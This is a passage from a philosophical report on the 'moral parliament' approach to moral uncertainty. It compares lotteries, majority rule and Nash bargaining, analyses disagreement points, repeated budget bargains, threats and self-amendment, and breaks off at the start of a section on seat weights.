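If the parliament started with the lottery and the delegates expected no deals, they would vote unanimously to adopt MaxParC. But A's motion for majority rule could still pass under MaxParC. On a yes-or-no ballot, A's delegates would rate the current rule at 0, and majority rule would win with probability 0.55. They expect more from that vote than from keeping the current rule, so they would have no interest in a consensus. If every delegation could add its own permanent rule and "always m" to the ballot,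 A's delegates would expect only 0.55 without a consensus, and all 100 delegates could safely support "always m". So conditional ballots help with amendments only if the ballot is open to counterproposals.

There is some evidence that people in a position like A's resist such methods. Heitzig and colleagues had 616 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk divide money in groups of five. They used plurality voting for eight rounds and MaxParC for eight, then chose a method for two more. About 32% chose MaxParC, compared with the 44.8% that the researchers had predicted for rational, self-interested participants. People were more likely to choose plurality if they had been in the majority more often or found MaxParC difficult, and imaginary delegates wouldn't have that difficulty. The experiment therefore supports the forecast that a majority will prefer majority rule, but the 32% is a poor guide to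 how a moral parliament would vote.

### Delegates who wrongly believe in a lottery

Newberry and Ord's device, which Bostrom had already proposed, is to let the delegates believe that a lottery decides the vote, while the option with the most votes actually wins. It was meant to remove the 50% threshold that gives a majority bloc absolute power, while avoiding the drawbacks of choosing at random. Newberry and Ord concede that real delegates would see through this, at least over time. The commenter on *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* thought the device too ad hoc and said it gives up much of the appeal of random voting.

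For amendments, the device has one clear advantage. C's delegates could propose to take over the parliament a thousand times, believing each time that they had a 15% chance, and they would always lose. But A's motion for majority rule would pass at the first attempt, not with probability 0.55. Even though A's majority already decides the votes, passing the motion would matter if the delegates had a deal on m, because once A's delegates believed that the majority decides, they would have no reason to renew the deal.

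Whether the delegates discover which rule they have depends on how often they disagree. When they vote unanimously for m, the lottery and plurality give the same result, so a parliament that always compromises never finds out. But if ten contested votes each split 55 to 45 for A, the probability that A wins all ten under a real lottery is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. After seeing A win all ten, a delegate who had started with a 1% suspicion that the largest bloc always wins would be about 80% sure of it.

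A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested delegates who would not remember having voted on an issue before, so that the parliament could eliminate options in several rounds while the delegates treated each round as the only one. The commenter was unsure, but thought delegates might still have to remember their binding agreements. In a parliament that amends itself, they would need to remember those agreements and also know which rules had already changed. An agent could perhaps give them the current rules without any record of past votes.

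Even delegates with no memory of past votes could ask to see how the agent counts votes. A's delegates would have every reason to move for an inspection, since they would lose nothing if they found a lottery and could win every vote if they found plurality. Their 55 votes would carry the motion, and they would learn that they already had absolute power. The device can therefore last only if the agent forbids the delegates to inspect or amend the counting rule. She can do that, but then the parliament can't amend all of its own rules.

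The false belief can also distort the vote. Suppose option a comes in two versions that A's delegates like equally, and 28 of them vote for one and 27 for the other. Under a real lottery the split wouldn't hurt them, because a would still have a 55% chance, but under plurality B's 30 delegates would win with option b. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that this can't happen if every vote has only two options, and suggested approval voting, in which a voter may support several options, for votes with more than two. But two-option votes would also rule out the counterproposals that deter A's motion under a real lottery.

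## Settling an amendment by Nash bargaining

When delegates vote on a rule, the result can depend on how many options the ballot lists and which motion comes first. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead apply a formula to all the available options at once to find the one that the theories would reach by bargaining. They designed it for ordinary decisions, such as donations, but it also works for amendments if each option is a whole set of rules. In the example parliament, the options could be the permanent rules "always a", "always b", "always c" and "always m", which have the same payoffs per decision as a, b, c and m.

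### The model

The bargainers are the theories in which the agent has some credence. Each has a choiceworthiness scale on which a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes. The available options include every lottery between other options, so their scores, plotted with one axis per theory, form a convex shape, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also require the scores to have limits, so a theory on which lying is infinitely bad can't take part until it has a finite scale.

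The model also needs a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. When a union bargains with an employer, this might be a strike. No party accepts less than it would get without an agreement, so the disagreement point rules out some options. It also affects the choice among the rest, because a party that would lose little if the talks failed can hold out for more.

Among the options that remain, the Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, has the largest value of

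(A's gain)^0.55 × (B's gain)^0.30 × (C's gain)^0.15

Each gain is the improvement on the disagreement point, and the exponents are the credences. Nash's original formula had no exponents. In 1950 he showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list. First, changing the units of one party's scale does not change the outcome. Second, no available option is better than the outcome for one party without being worse for another. Third, parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Fourth, removing an option that would not have won does not change the outcome. Adding the exponents drops the third condition, so that a theory with more credence has more influence.

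The formula needs no comparison between theories because it multiplies gains instead of adding them. If A's delegates scored options from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, all their gains would be 100 times larger. The product for every option would grow by the same factor, 100^0.55 or about 12.6, so the same option would win. Adding a constant to A's scores changes nothing either, since it cancels when we subtract the disagreement payoff. The drawback is that the formula can't reflect that a decision matters enormously on one theory and hardly at all on another.

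Maximising this product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the theories' gains, weighted by credence. For any given theory, doubling its gain therefore counts the same whether the gain goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.35 to 0.7. As a gain shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so if any available option gives every theory more than its disagreement payoff, the Nash solution does too, even for a theory with 1% credence. This is the formula's main protection for minorities, but it guarantees them only some gain over their disagreement payoff.

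### Two delegations and one amendment

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove two results for the simplest conflict, in which two theories rank two options in opposite orders. Suppose, for example, that 75 delegates want an amendment and 25 oppose it. Each delegation scores 1 if it gets its way and 0 if it doesn't.

Their Proposition 1 covers the case where the disagreement point is each theory's worst available outcome. The Nash solution is then the random dictator, so the amendment passes with probability 0.75, the same as under the proportional lottery when the delegates make no deal.

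Proposition 3 covers every other disagreement point. The method starts with the straight line through the two options on the graph, extended in both directions. The relevant part is the stretch on which neither theory falls below its disagreement payoff. The Nash solution is the available option or lottery nearest to the point that a random dictator would give if the ends of this stretch were the two options. The table gives this report's own figures from applying the method to the 75 and 25 delegates.

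| Disagreement point (for the amendment, against it) | Random dictator on the extended line | Chance that the amendment passes |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): each side gets its worst outcome | (0.75, 0.25) | 75% |
| (0.4, 0): the larger side does better without a deal | (0.85, 0.15) | 85% |
| (−4, 0): a breakdown would be terrible for the larger side | (−0.25, 1.25), which is out of reach | 0% |
| (0, 1): the present rules continue | (0, 1) | 0% |

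In the third row, the 25 delegates get their way with certainty because a breakdown would hurt the other side so much more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this, which shows that the formula isn't immune to fanaticism. On the same 0-to-1 scale, a theory with 1% credence would dictate the decision if a breakdown left that theory at its worst available outcome and the other theory more than 99 points below its own.

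In the last row, the present rules stay in place if the delegates fail to agree. Any chance of the amendment would make the 25 delegates worse off, so the formula keeps the present rules, as it would if a single delegate opposed the other 99.

### Candidates for the disagreement point

No fact determines the disagreement point, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat it as a free choice. They discuss several candidates, to be judged by whether the resulting advice is sensible.

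One possible disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, which gives every theory the worst score it could get from the available options. This point need not be a possible outcome. In the example parliament it is (0, 0, 0), although every available option scores above zero for at least one theory. The modeller must choose whether to take the worst score over all the options or only over those on the Pareto frontier, where no theory can do better without another doing worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the difference with Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and divides his credence between two kinds of utilitarianism.

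| Proposal | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would choose the rat research, since cash transfers are better on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it plausible that Abdullah should decide as if he had never received that application. Calculated over the Pareto frontier, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0), and with equal credences, by this report's calculation, the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. Calculated over all four proposals, the point drops to (−50, 0) and the solution switches to cash transfers. The humans-only theory thus gains from a proposal that nobody would fund, which is a good reason to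 use the Pareto frontier.

Another candidate is the random dictator, which Greaves uses in her slides. With only two options that the theories rank in opposite orders, the Nash solution is the same lottery. In one of her cases, a person is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than refraining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. Under the bargaining model she should eat meat with 90% probability, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably mean refraining. There is no third option that could serve as a concession, so the result doesn't reflect how much more is at stake on the theory that condemns meat. The random dictator is also undefined when one theory ranks two options joint first and other theories rank one of them above the other. That could easily happen with amendments, because A's delegates might be equally happy with two rules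 that both lead to a.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention disagreement points set from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing. For an amendment, the natural equivalent is keeping the present rules. Under simple majority, the example parliament would start from (1, 0, 0). Under the proportional lottery without deals, it would start from (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), the same point as under a random dictator. If the parliament used the lottery and had a working deal on m, it would start from (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). No amendment could then help one theory without hurting another, so the formula would leave the rules unchanged. It would also leave majority rule unchanged, because that is the best possible rule for A.

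### Four disagreement points in the example parliament

The next table gives the Nash solution for the example parliament from four disagreement points. Everything in it except the formula is this report's own calculation. The calculations assume fixed credences of 55%, 30% and 15%, an enforceable agreement, and the payoffs given earlier for a, b, c and m. The point (0.8, 0, 0) represents majority rule in which one decision in five lapses and a lapse is worth 0 to everyone.

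| If there is no agreement | Disagreement point (A, B, C) | Nash solution (A, B, C) | How the parliament achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst outcome | (0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | m for certain |
| A random dictator decides | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | (0.74, 0.62, 0.62) | 12% a, 88% m |
| Majority rule continues, with lapses | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.91, 0.21, 0.21) | 70% a, 30% m |
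| Majority rule continues, without lapses | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | a for certain |

The third row is the easiest to work through. A's delegates won't accept less than 0.8. The only efficient options that give them so much are lotteries between a and m, since any chance of b or c wastes something that m could provide. If a has probability t, A gets t + 0.7(1 − t) = 0.7 + 0.3t, while B and C get 0.7(1 − t) each. The gains over the disagreement point are 0.3t − 0.1 for A and 0.7(1 − t) for each of the others. B's and C's gains are equal, so their exponents add up to 0.45, and the quantity to maximise is

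(0.3t − 0.1)^0.55 × (0.7(1 − t))^0.45

The logarithm of the Nash product is largest when 0.55 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3t − 0.1) equals 0.45 ÷ (1 − t), which happens at t = 0.7. A therefore gets 0.7 + 0.21 = 0.91, and B and C get 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The same steps work whenever B and C get nothing without an agreement and A gets some amount x of at least one third. A then receives 0.55 + 0.45x, which is x plus 55% of the distance from x to 1. B and C receive 1.05(1 − x) each. Their payoffs fall steadily as x rises, with no threshold at which their values suddenly disappear, and reach zero at x = 1, when A needs nothing from them.

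The table shows that credences and options alone don't determine a theory's payoff. The seats and the compromise m are the same in every row, but B's payoff ranges from 0.7 to 0 depending on the disagreement point. A designer who specifies a bargaining formula and careful credences but leaves the disagreement point vague has not yet decided whether minority theories will have any influence.

A theory with a positive payoff may still lose its seats. If B's delegates care only about outcomes, they would accept a binding agreement that gave them 0.62 per decision and abolished their delegation. The value of B's share can't be compared with that of C's, because their payoffs are on separate scales. B has twice as many seats as C, but their payoffs are numerically equal in every solution, since the only efficient way to favour A is to move from m towards a, which lowers both payoffs equally. The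 results also depend on m being a good compromise. If m were worth only 0.3 to each theory, the Nash solution from (0, 0, 0) would be the random dictator lottery, with payoffs of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15.

### Other ways to settle the bargain

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention but don't investigate, is the best-known alternative to Nash's. It picks the efficient option that gives every party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. With three parties, such an option may not exist, so the following calculations maximize the smallest fraction.

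The solution for the example parliament is (0.75, 0.59, 0.59) when the disagreement point is the random dictator point, and (0.90, 0.23, 0.23) when it is (0.8, 0, 0). It matches the Nash solution for the other two disagreement points. Changing the formula moves the payoffs by a few hundredths, while changing the disagreement point moves B's payoff by up to 0.7.

In its standard form, however, Kalai-Smorodinsky uses credences only if they affect the disagreement point. From (0, 0, 0), it would still pick m if the agent's credence in A rose to 90%, whereas the Nash solution would give A 0.90 and each of the others 0.23. Kalai-Smorodinsky also breaks Nash's condition about removing options. Suppose a simpler parliament has two equal delegations, A and B, with options a, b and the compromise m, and a disagreement point of zero. Both formulas pick m. If an amendment bans a, the Nash solution is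 still m, but Kalai-Smorodinsky moves to about 0.54 for A and 0.77 for B. A's delegates lose because they can no longer hope for a, even though the parliament would never have chosen it. Some economists think that such hopes should count in a bargain. In a self-amending parliament, though, counting them gives delegates a reason to fight over bans that have no direct effect.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness has no disagreement point, so no delegation can do better by being able to walk away. If the theories share a scale, it picks m in all four rows of the table. But once the credence in A passes 70%, it switches to a and leaves B and C with 0. At 71%, the Nash solution from (0, 0, 0) would give A 0.71 and B and C 0.68 each.

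Kaczmarek and colleagues combine Nash's formula with a different disagreement point. If the theories' representatives make no deal, each spends a share of the agent's resources, proportional to the agent's credence in its theory, as that theory recommends. In their main example, Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that reverses this. If d is the percentage she gives to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, so she would maximise it by giving everything to deworming. In the bargaining model, no deal would benefit both theories, so the money is split 60 to 40. Many donors divide their money this way, and Kaczmarek and colleagues want a theory that explains why they should.

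When the representatives can trade, the size of their shares affects the deal. When Jane was equally torn between utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the representatives agreed to put everything into malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the fertility and contraception charities at 10 or −10, depending on the theory, and the nets at 3 on both. With 80% credence in utilitarianism, by this report's calculation, utilitarianism would get 6 and anti-natalism −6 without a deal. The Nash solution is then about 56% for fertility and 44% for nets. The utilitarian representative still compromises, but less than when credence was equal, because the anti-natalist representative has less money to cancel her donations.

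Rules can't always be divided like money. When they can't, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to its theory's credence, and let the representatives make contracts before the draw. In one of their cases, giraffes and canaries are trapped in two flooding mineshafts. One theory values the animals equally, while the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss between the two shafts is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts unblocked saves some of each species and is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to it.

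In the example parliament, tickets make the random dictator the disagreement point. The result still differs from the one in the table because Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's formula without the exponents. That version picks m and gives every theory 0.7. They call the difference unimportant for their purposes, but it gives A's delegates about 0.04 less per decision. Without the exponents, A's delegates would also get more if the agent counted A as two theories, which the exponents prevent.

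### Bargaining or expected choiceworthiness

One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's two main objections to bargaining is that its answers depend on how an agent groups her decisions. Besides their decisionist reply, Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that the same problem affects a rival method, the version of expected choiceworthiness that avoids exchange rates by giving every theory's scores an equal spread.

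Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerns risk. The logarithm makes the formula penalize leaving any theory with a small average gain, but the formula ignores the gambles behind that average. One of their examples has two equally likely theories and two equally likely states of the world. The first act scores 2 and 1 on the theories in one state and 1 and 2 in the other, so it averages 1.5 on both. The second act scores 2 and 1 in either state. The two acts have equal expected choiceworthiness. From a disagreement point of zero, their weighted Nash products are 1.5 and about 1.41, so the bargaining model ranks the first act higher.

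Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the Nash solution's support for splitting resources is the wrong kind of caution. In their example, James is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with improving animal welfare, and feels drawn to splitting his donations. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, the Nash solution supports a split in proportion to his credences. But it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause as equally good, and most people who want to split would disagree. Greaves adds that people are also drawn to splitting when they are unsure about facts, which the Nash solution does not explain.

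This objection matters more for amendments than for donations. In the third row of the table, B's delegates get 0.21. They could receive this through a rule that picks a in seven decisions out of ten and m in the other three, or through a single draw with a 70% chance of "always a". The formula treats these as equivalent, although the second would probably eliminate B's and C's values permanently. A designer could choose to spread the shares over many decisions without changing any delegation's expected payoff. This makes the procedure safer, but it doesn't answer Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's point that the formula doesn't capture why people want to split. If the agent instead took whichever option was most likely to win the lottery, the minorities here would do worse, because it would choose "always a" and leave them with nothing.

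The strongest consideration on the other side is that Nash bargaining limits fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, so if she maximises expected choiceworthiness on one scale, she could end up devoting nearly all her money and energy to them. The Nash solution doesn't change if the insect theory's scores are multiplied by a billion. The insect theory can dominate only if a breakdown in bargaining would be disastrous for the common-sense theory, as in the example with 75 and 25 delegates.

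Expected utility theory is also open to the charge of fanaticism when the uncertainty is about facts, but *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) uses a pair of cases to argue that fanaticism is still a fault when the uncertainty is moral. It doesn't seem a mistake to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives to saving one life for certain. It does seem a mistake to pass up saving a life in order to convert someone to a religion one thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, even if that religion values a conversion as much as a billion lives. Expected choiceworthiness treats the cases alike. The contrast has some force, though a defender could say that it comes from doubts about how to compare conversions with lives, not from the structure of moral uncertainty.

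Plant tentatively prefers bargaining. He lists eight things a theory of moral uncertainty should do and thinks bargaining does six of them, including responding to stakes, avoiding fanaticism and justifying donors who spread their money. He is unsure whether it can explain why ethics is worth studying, since a representative who is certain of her theory has nothing to learn and cares only about which way the shares will move. He is also unsure how it should handle uncertainty about the theory of moral uncertainty itself.

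Greaves and Cotton-Barratt now leave the comparison open, but Greaves's slides contain a further difficulty for bargaining that the replies don't resolve. If the example parliament also includes a delegate for a theory on which all outcomes are equally good, her gain is always zero. The product is then zero for every option, so the formula can't choose between a, b, c and m.

Kaczmarek and colleagues see a benefit in a milder form of this indifference. If common-sense morality is indifferent to whether a man gives his savings to charity or buys a car, their model permits him to do either with that theory's share, whereas expected choiceworthiness favours giving it all away because of his slight credence in a more demanding view. But a single indifferent delegate prevents the formula from giving an answer on any question, even one where the other 99 agree. If the agent left such theories out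 of the product, the formula would ignore a perfectly indifferent delegate but give full weight to one who preferred c, however slightly, because it cannot measure how little she cares.

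## Who sets the disagreement point, and what happens when bargains repeat

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave the disagreement point open because moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. A parliament that can amend itself looks like an exception. When its delegates fail to agree on an amendment, the present rules stay in force, so the disagreement point could be what each theory gets under those rules.

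### The present rules as the disagreement point

Kalandrakis (2007), in *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo*, observes that all existing constitutional democracies put new legislation to a final vote against the status quo.

The idea has two problems if the parliament settles ordinary decisions by bargaining. First, the present rules already contain a disagreement point for those decisions, and somebody must have chosen it. Second, the bargain that delegates reach from that point is efficient, so using its payoffs as the disagreement point for amendments would keep the rules from changing, just as a working deal on m does.

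Voting rules avoid this problem, because a vote produces a decision whether or not the delegates agree. But a voting rule's value can depend on how the delegates behave after talks fail. In the example parliament, the proportional lottery is worth 0.7 to each theory only if the delegates still keep their deal on m. Because the delegates are imaginary, the agent has to stipulate whether they would.

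The founding rules replaced nothing, so there are no earlier rules to fall back on. Even where there is a fact about what would happen if bargaining failed, it may not deserve any weight. For instance, the formula would preserve simple majority even if the agent had adopted it without much thought, so the present rules are only as good a starting point as the founder made them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

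A fixed budget of money or time shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose each theory cares only about the part of the budget that goes to its own cause, and values every dollar of that part equally. Let the surplus be whatever remains after each theory has received its disagreement share. The Nash solution maximises the sum of the logarithms of the theories' gains, weighted by credence, and the gains must add up to the surplus. At the maximum, moving a dollar from one theory to another cannot raise the sum, which requires credence divided by gain to be the same for every theory. Each gain is therefore proportional to credence, and because the credences add up to 1:

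final share = disagreement share + credence × surplus

This derivation and the other calculations in this section are this report's own, except where a source is named. They assume credences of 55%, 30% and 15% unless stated otherwise.

| Disagreement shares (A, B, C) | Surplus | Final shares (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.855, 0.13, 0.015) |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) |
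| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) |
| (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0 | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) |

C has the same credence in every row but receives anything from 1.5% to 26% of the budget. Credence affects only how the theories divide the surplus, so it matters little when they would lose little from a breakdown. A theory receives a larger share of the budget than its credence if its share of the disagreement total exceeds its credence. A has eight ninths of that total in the first row but only a third in the second, where it receives only 42% of the budget despite holding 55 seats.

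If the disagreement shares are proportional to the credences, the final shares equal the credences, whatever the disagreement total is. A designer who chooses such a disagreement point therefore doesn't need to estimate how much a breakdown would waste.

### Three conventions for a series of bargains

A parliament that divides its budget every year also needs a convention for setting next year's disagreement point. Suppose the first bargain starts from (0.8, 0.1, 0) and later budgets are the same size.

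| Disagreement point from the second year | Year 2 (A, B, C) | Year 11 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agreement | (0.855, 0.13, 0.015) | (0.855, 0.13, 0.015) |
| Last year's agreement, less a tenth of each share | (0.82, 0.15, 0.03) | (0.66, 0.24, 0.10) |
| The random dictator | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) |

If last year's agreement becomes the disagreement point, it uses up the whole budget and leaves no surplus to divide, so the shares stay fixed even if the agent becomes 99% sure of C. If the budget doubled, the delegates would divide the new half in proportion to credence, and C's share of the total would rise from 1.5% to about 8%. If the budget shrank, the theories couldn't all receive last year's amounts, and the formula would give no answer.

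When the disagreement point resets to the random dictator, there is no surplus either, but each year's shares follow the agent's current credences. However, agreements don't last. If C's delegates gave up money this year in return for a larger share next year, the reset would cancel the larger share unless the agent enforced the trade separately.

In the middle row, failing to renew an agreement would waste a tenth of every theory's share. Each year the delegates divide the tenth they save by agreeing in proportion to credence, so each theory's share moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards its credence. The more a failure would waste, the faster a neglected theory catches up.

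Governments face a similar choice between mandatory spending, which continues until legislators change the law, and discretionary spending, which stops unless they agree on it again. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen, Eraslan and colleagues show that a budget of only one kind typically leads to inefficiency over time, and that an all-mandatory budget can be inefficient even within a single period. They restore efficiency with more flexible arrangements, such as sunset provisions, which give a programme an expiry date, and programmes whose size depends on circumstances. A moral parliament could do something like the second by tying C's share to the agent's credence in C. But efficiency alone wouldn't give C's delegates a reason to ask for this, because the frozen division of the fixed budget is already efficient, even though C still gets 1.5%.

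### When a majority can override the last agreement

The shares in the table stop changing because the Nash formula never gives a theory less than its disagreement payoff. Under majority voting, the last agreement gives a theory much less protection.

In Kalandrakis's model, a committee with an odd number of members, at least five, divides a new dollar every period. A randomly chosen member proposes a division. If a majority approves, the committee adopts it, and otherwise it repeats last period's division. Kalandrakis finds an equilibrium in which the proposer takes the entire dollar in every period after the first two, however patient the members are and whatever division they started from. This happens even though a member who takes too much today leaves many others with little to lose by backing a rival's extreme proposal tomorrow, which might be expected to encourage moderation.

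In a committee of five, for example, the first proposer needs two other votes, so she pays at most two colleagues and leaves at least two with nothing. The next proposer can get votes free from members who have nothing, and has to pay at most one colleague. By the third period, at least three members have nothing, so any proposer can find two free votes and keep the whole dollar. *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis, 2001) studies the same game with three legislators. The 2007 paper reports that the proposer also takes everything in the long run with three members, although this can take longer because an excluded member who gets to propose can't take the whole dollar while both colleagues still have something to lose.

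The result doesn't fit the example parliament, where A's 55 delegates can win any majority vote alone. It fits better if the seats are 40, 35 and 25, because any two delegations then form a majority. If each theory's chance of proposing also equalled its credence, its long-run average share would equal its credence too, but each year one theory would take everything. So a parliament that uses last year's agreement as its disagreement point could still end up with a randomly chosen dictator each year.

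Three qualifications matter for amendments. If one member always makes the proposals, she takes everything in every period but the first, even when the voters look far ahead, so control of the agenda can be worth more than seats. The equilibrium also no longer holds if each extra dollar is worth sufficiently less than the one before. Finally, the result concerns dividing money. According to Kalandrakis, David Baron found in 1996 that a committee choosing a point on a single line, such as how strict a standard should be, moves towards the median member's preference. In the example parliament, the median delegate on every such question belongs to A.

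### Demands and threats

Resetting the disagreement point every year has a hidden drawback if delegates can commit themselves to demands. In Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), two players divide a unit of value in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand of at least half. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the whole, that period's value is lost. If both stay flexible, they divide the value according to the status quo.

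Pei first supposes that the players can't influence the status quo, as would be the case if it were reset every year. If they respond only to the current status quo, neither commits to demanding less than everything. Committing to one's status quo share or less is pointless, since a player loses nothing by staying flexible. Once both players know this, demanding everything some of the time is better than demanding a moderate amount every time.

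Pei then makes the last agreed division the new status quo. When players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are now equilibria in which both demand exactly half in nearly every period. Each player accepts the small loss from committing because a rival could otherwise demand everything, and that division would then become the status quo.

This is some evidence for letting agreements carry over, but I wouldn't rely on it much. Pei proves that such equilibria exist, not that players would find them. The model has no equivalent of credence, so a fair share is half for each player. A player whose status quo share is close to the whole also keeps getting nearly everything. A simpler remedy is for the agent to bar delegates from committing to demands.

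A fourth convention would let the parties set the disagreement point by choosing threats. In 1953, John Nash extended his model so that each party first names what it will do if the talks fail, and the disagreement point is what would happen if they all did it. In the budget example, a theory gains by raising its own disagreement share or lowering the others'. Suppose the disagreement shares start at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and A's delegates can threaten to leave B and C with nothing while A keeps its 0.2. The disagreement shares become (0.2, 0, 0), and A's final share rises from 0.42 to 0.64. If C's delegates could make the same threat against A and B, C's share would rise only from 0.26 to 0.32.

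A threat can benefit a delegation even if carrying it out would reduce that delegation's own disagreement share. This happens when the reduction in its own share, divided by the total reduction in the others' shares, is less than its theory's odds (the theory's credence divided by the combined credence in all the other theories). These odds are about 1.22 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.18 for C. Most threats would be very bad by the standards of a theory that condemns harming people, so this convention favours theories that object less to harm, as well as theories with more credence.

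Equal power to harm doesn't produce equal shares either. Suppose a breakdown would leave every theory at −1, while receiving the whole budget would put it at +1. The surplus formula would then give C a negative share. If shares can't be negative, the Nash solution gives about 0.94 to A, 0.06 to B and nothing to C.

A small delegation can also take control if its threat is powerful enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a condition for one theory to dictate a choice between two options. With 75 delegates for an amendment, 25 against, and outcomes scored from 0 to 1 as before, the condition lets the 25 dictate the result if their threat would push the larger side more than 3 points below its worst available outcome. The threshold rises to 6 points if carrying out the threat would also put the smaller side 1 point below its own worst outcome. Threats could therefore bring back the fanaticism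 that bargaining was supposed to limit.

Plant considers the case in which the theory with more credence overpowers the other. He expects this to be rare, because each theory is entitled to a share of the agent's future resources, and the weaker one can refuse to cooperate later. This deterrent lasts only as long as the weaker theory has something to withhold, so an amendment that abolishes its share would remove it.

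The agent can rule out threats, because she is the one who would have to carry them out. Kaczmarek and colleagues come close to this with a model in which one representative's spending may undo another's, but none does harm merely to improve its bargaining position.

### Letting the parliament choose the point

The delegates could choose the disagreement point themselves. In the example parliament, the four points compared earlier give A 0.7, 0.74, 0.91 and 1, while B and C each get 0.7, 0.62, 0.21 and 0. A's delegates therefore rank the points in the opposite order from B's and C's. Under simple majority, A's 55 delegates pick the last point, which leaves the others with nothing. Under a two-thirds requirement, no point can replace another, so the parliament keeps whichever it started with. A lottery between the first and last points, weighted by the number of delegates who prefer each,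 has an expected value of 0.865 for A and 0.315 for each of the others.

Bargaining over the disagreement point doesn't help. Suppose the delegates bargain over which of the four points to adopt, with the random dictator as the disagreement point. The possible results are lotteries between a and m, including the original solution under the random dictator. Removing options that would not have won doesn't change the Nash solution, so the delegates again arrive at about (0.74, 0.62, 0.62), which means they choose the random dictator. By the same reasoning, each of the other three points would also be chosen if it governed the bargain over its own replacement, so passing this test is no evidence in a point's favour.

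The parliament therefore needs a rule for choosing the point, and the delegates would disagree about that rule for the same reasons. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock met this regress when they asked how people would choose a constitution. They stopped it by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage, which they thought possible because people don't yet know which side they will be on in later votes. A's delegates already know which side they are on. If the agent hid this from them, and gave each delegate a 55%, 30% or 15% chance of representing A, B or C, the four points would be worth an average of about 0.70, 0.68, 0.60 and 0.55 to every delegate. All 100 would choose the point at which each theory gets its worst outcome. But these averages assume that the theories share a scale, and one reason for bargaining was to avoid that assumption.

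A more ambitious answer accepts uncertainty at every level and looks for a point where the results converge. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to two disagreement points for the budget: (0.8, 0.1, 0), which gives A 0.855, and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which gives A 0.42. She is also unsure how to combine these results, so she gives half her credence to averaging them and half to a cautious rule that goes halfway from the average towards the result less favourable to the largest theory. These rules give A 0.64 and 0.53. She is now unsure between those two figures, so she applies the same rules to them and gets 0.58 and 0.56. Each round cuts the gap to a quarter of its size, and the results converge on 0.565 for A, about 0.26 for B and 0.18 for C. Budget shares are convenient here because they provide a common unit without any comparison of the theories' values.

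The process is guaranteed to converge if the agent considers a finite number of rules and holds the same credences about them at every level, and if each rule always gives an answer, responds smoothly to the answers below it, and compromises whenever those answers differ. A rule that never compromises can determine the final answer even if she gives it little credence. Suppose she gives 99% credence to averaging and 1% to always choosing the answer best for A. The highest answer then stays at 0.855 at every level, and the average rises until it converges to 0.855. If she also gives some credence to always choosing the answer worst for A, the range of answers never narrows.

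Partisan delegates are such uncompromising rules, because A's delegates would always pick the answer best for A, while B's and C's would always pick the answer worst for A. So only the agent's own credences about the rules, not the delegates, can end the process.

The agent's remaining option is to fix the disagreement point herself and not allow amendments to change it. Some philosophers think any regress of this kind has to end in a norm that binds people whatever they believe about it. For a divisible budget, shares proportional to her current credences are a reasonable choice. No delegation can then improve its position with threats, and the result doesn't depend on a guess about what a breakdown would waste. For decisions that can't be divided, the nearest equivalent is the random dictator. In the example parliament, that still gives A's delegates slightly more than the 0.7 that m would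 give them.

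## Changing the seat weights

Even if the agent ties the disagreement point to her current credences, a theory's influence depends on how those credences change and whether the seat weights change with them. The weights can also change when credences don't, if the delegates vote to redistribute them or someone outside the parliament rewrites them.

| Cause of the change | Who gains seats | Who loses seats |
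|---|---|---|
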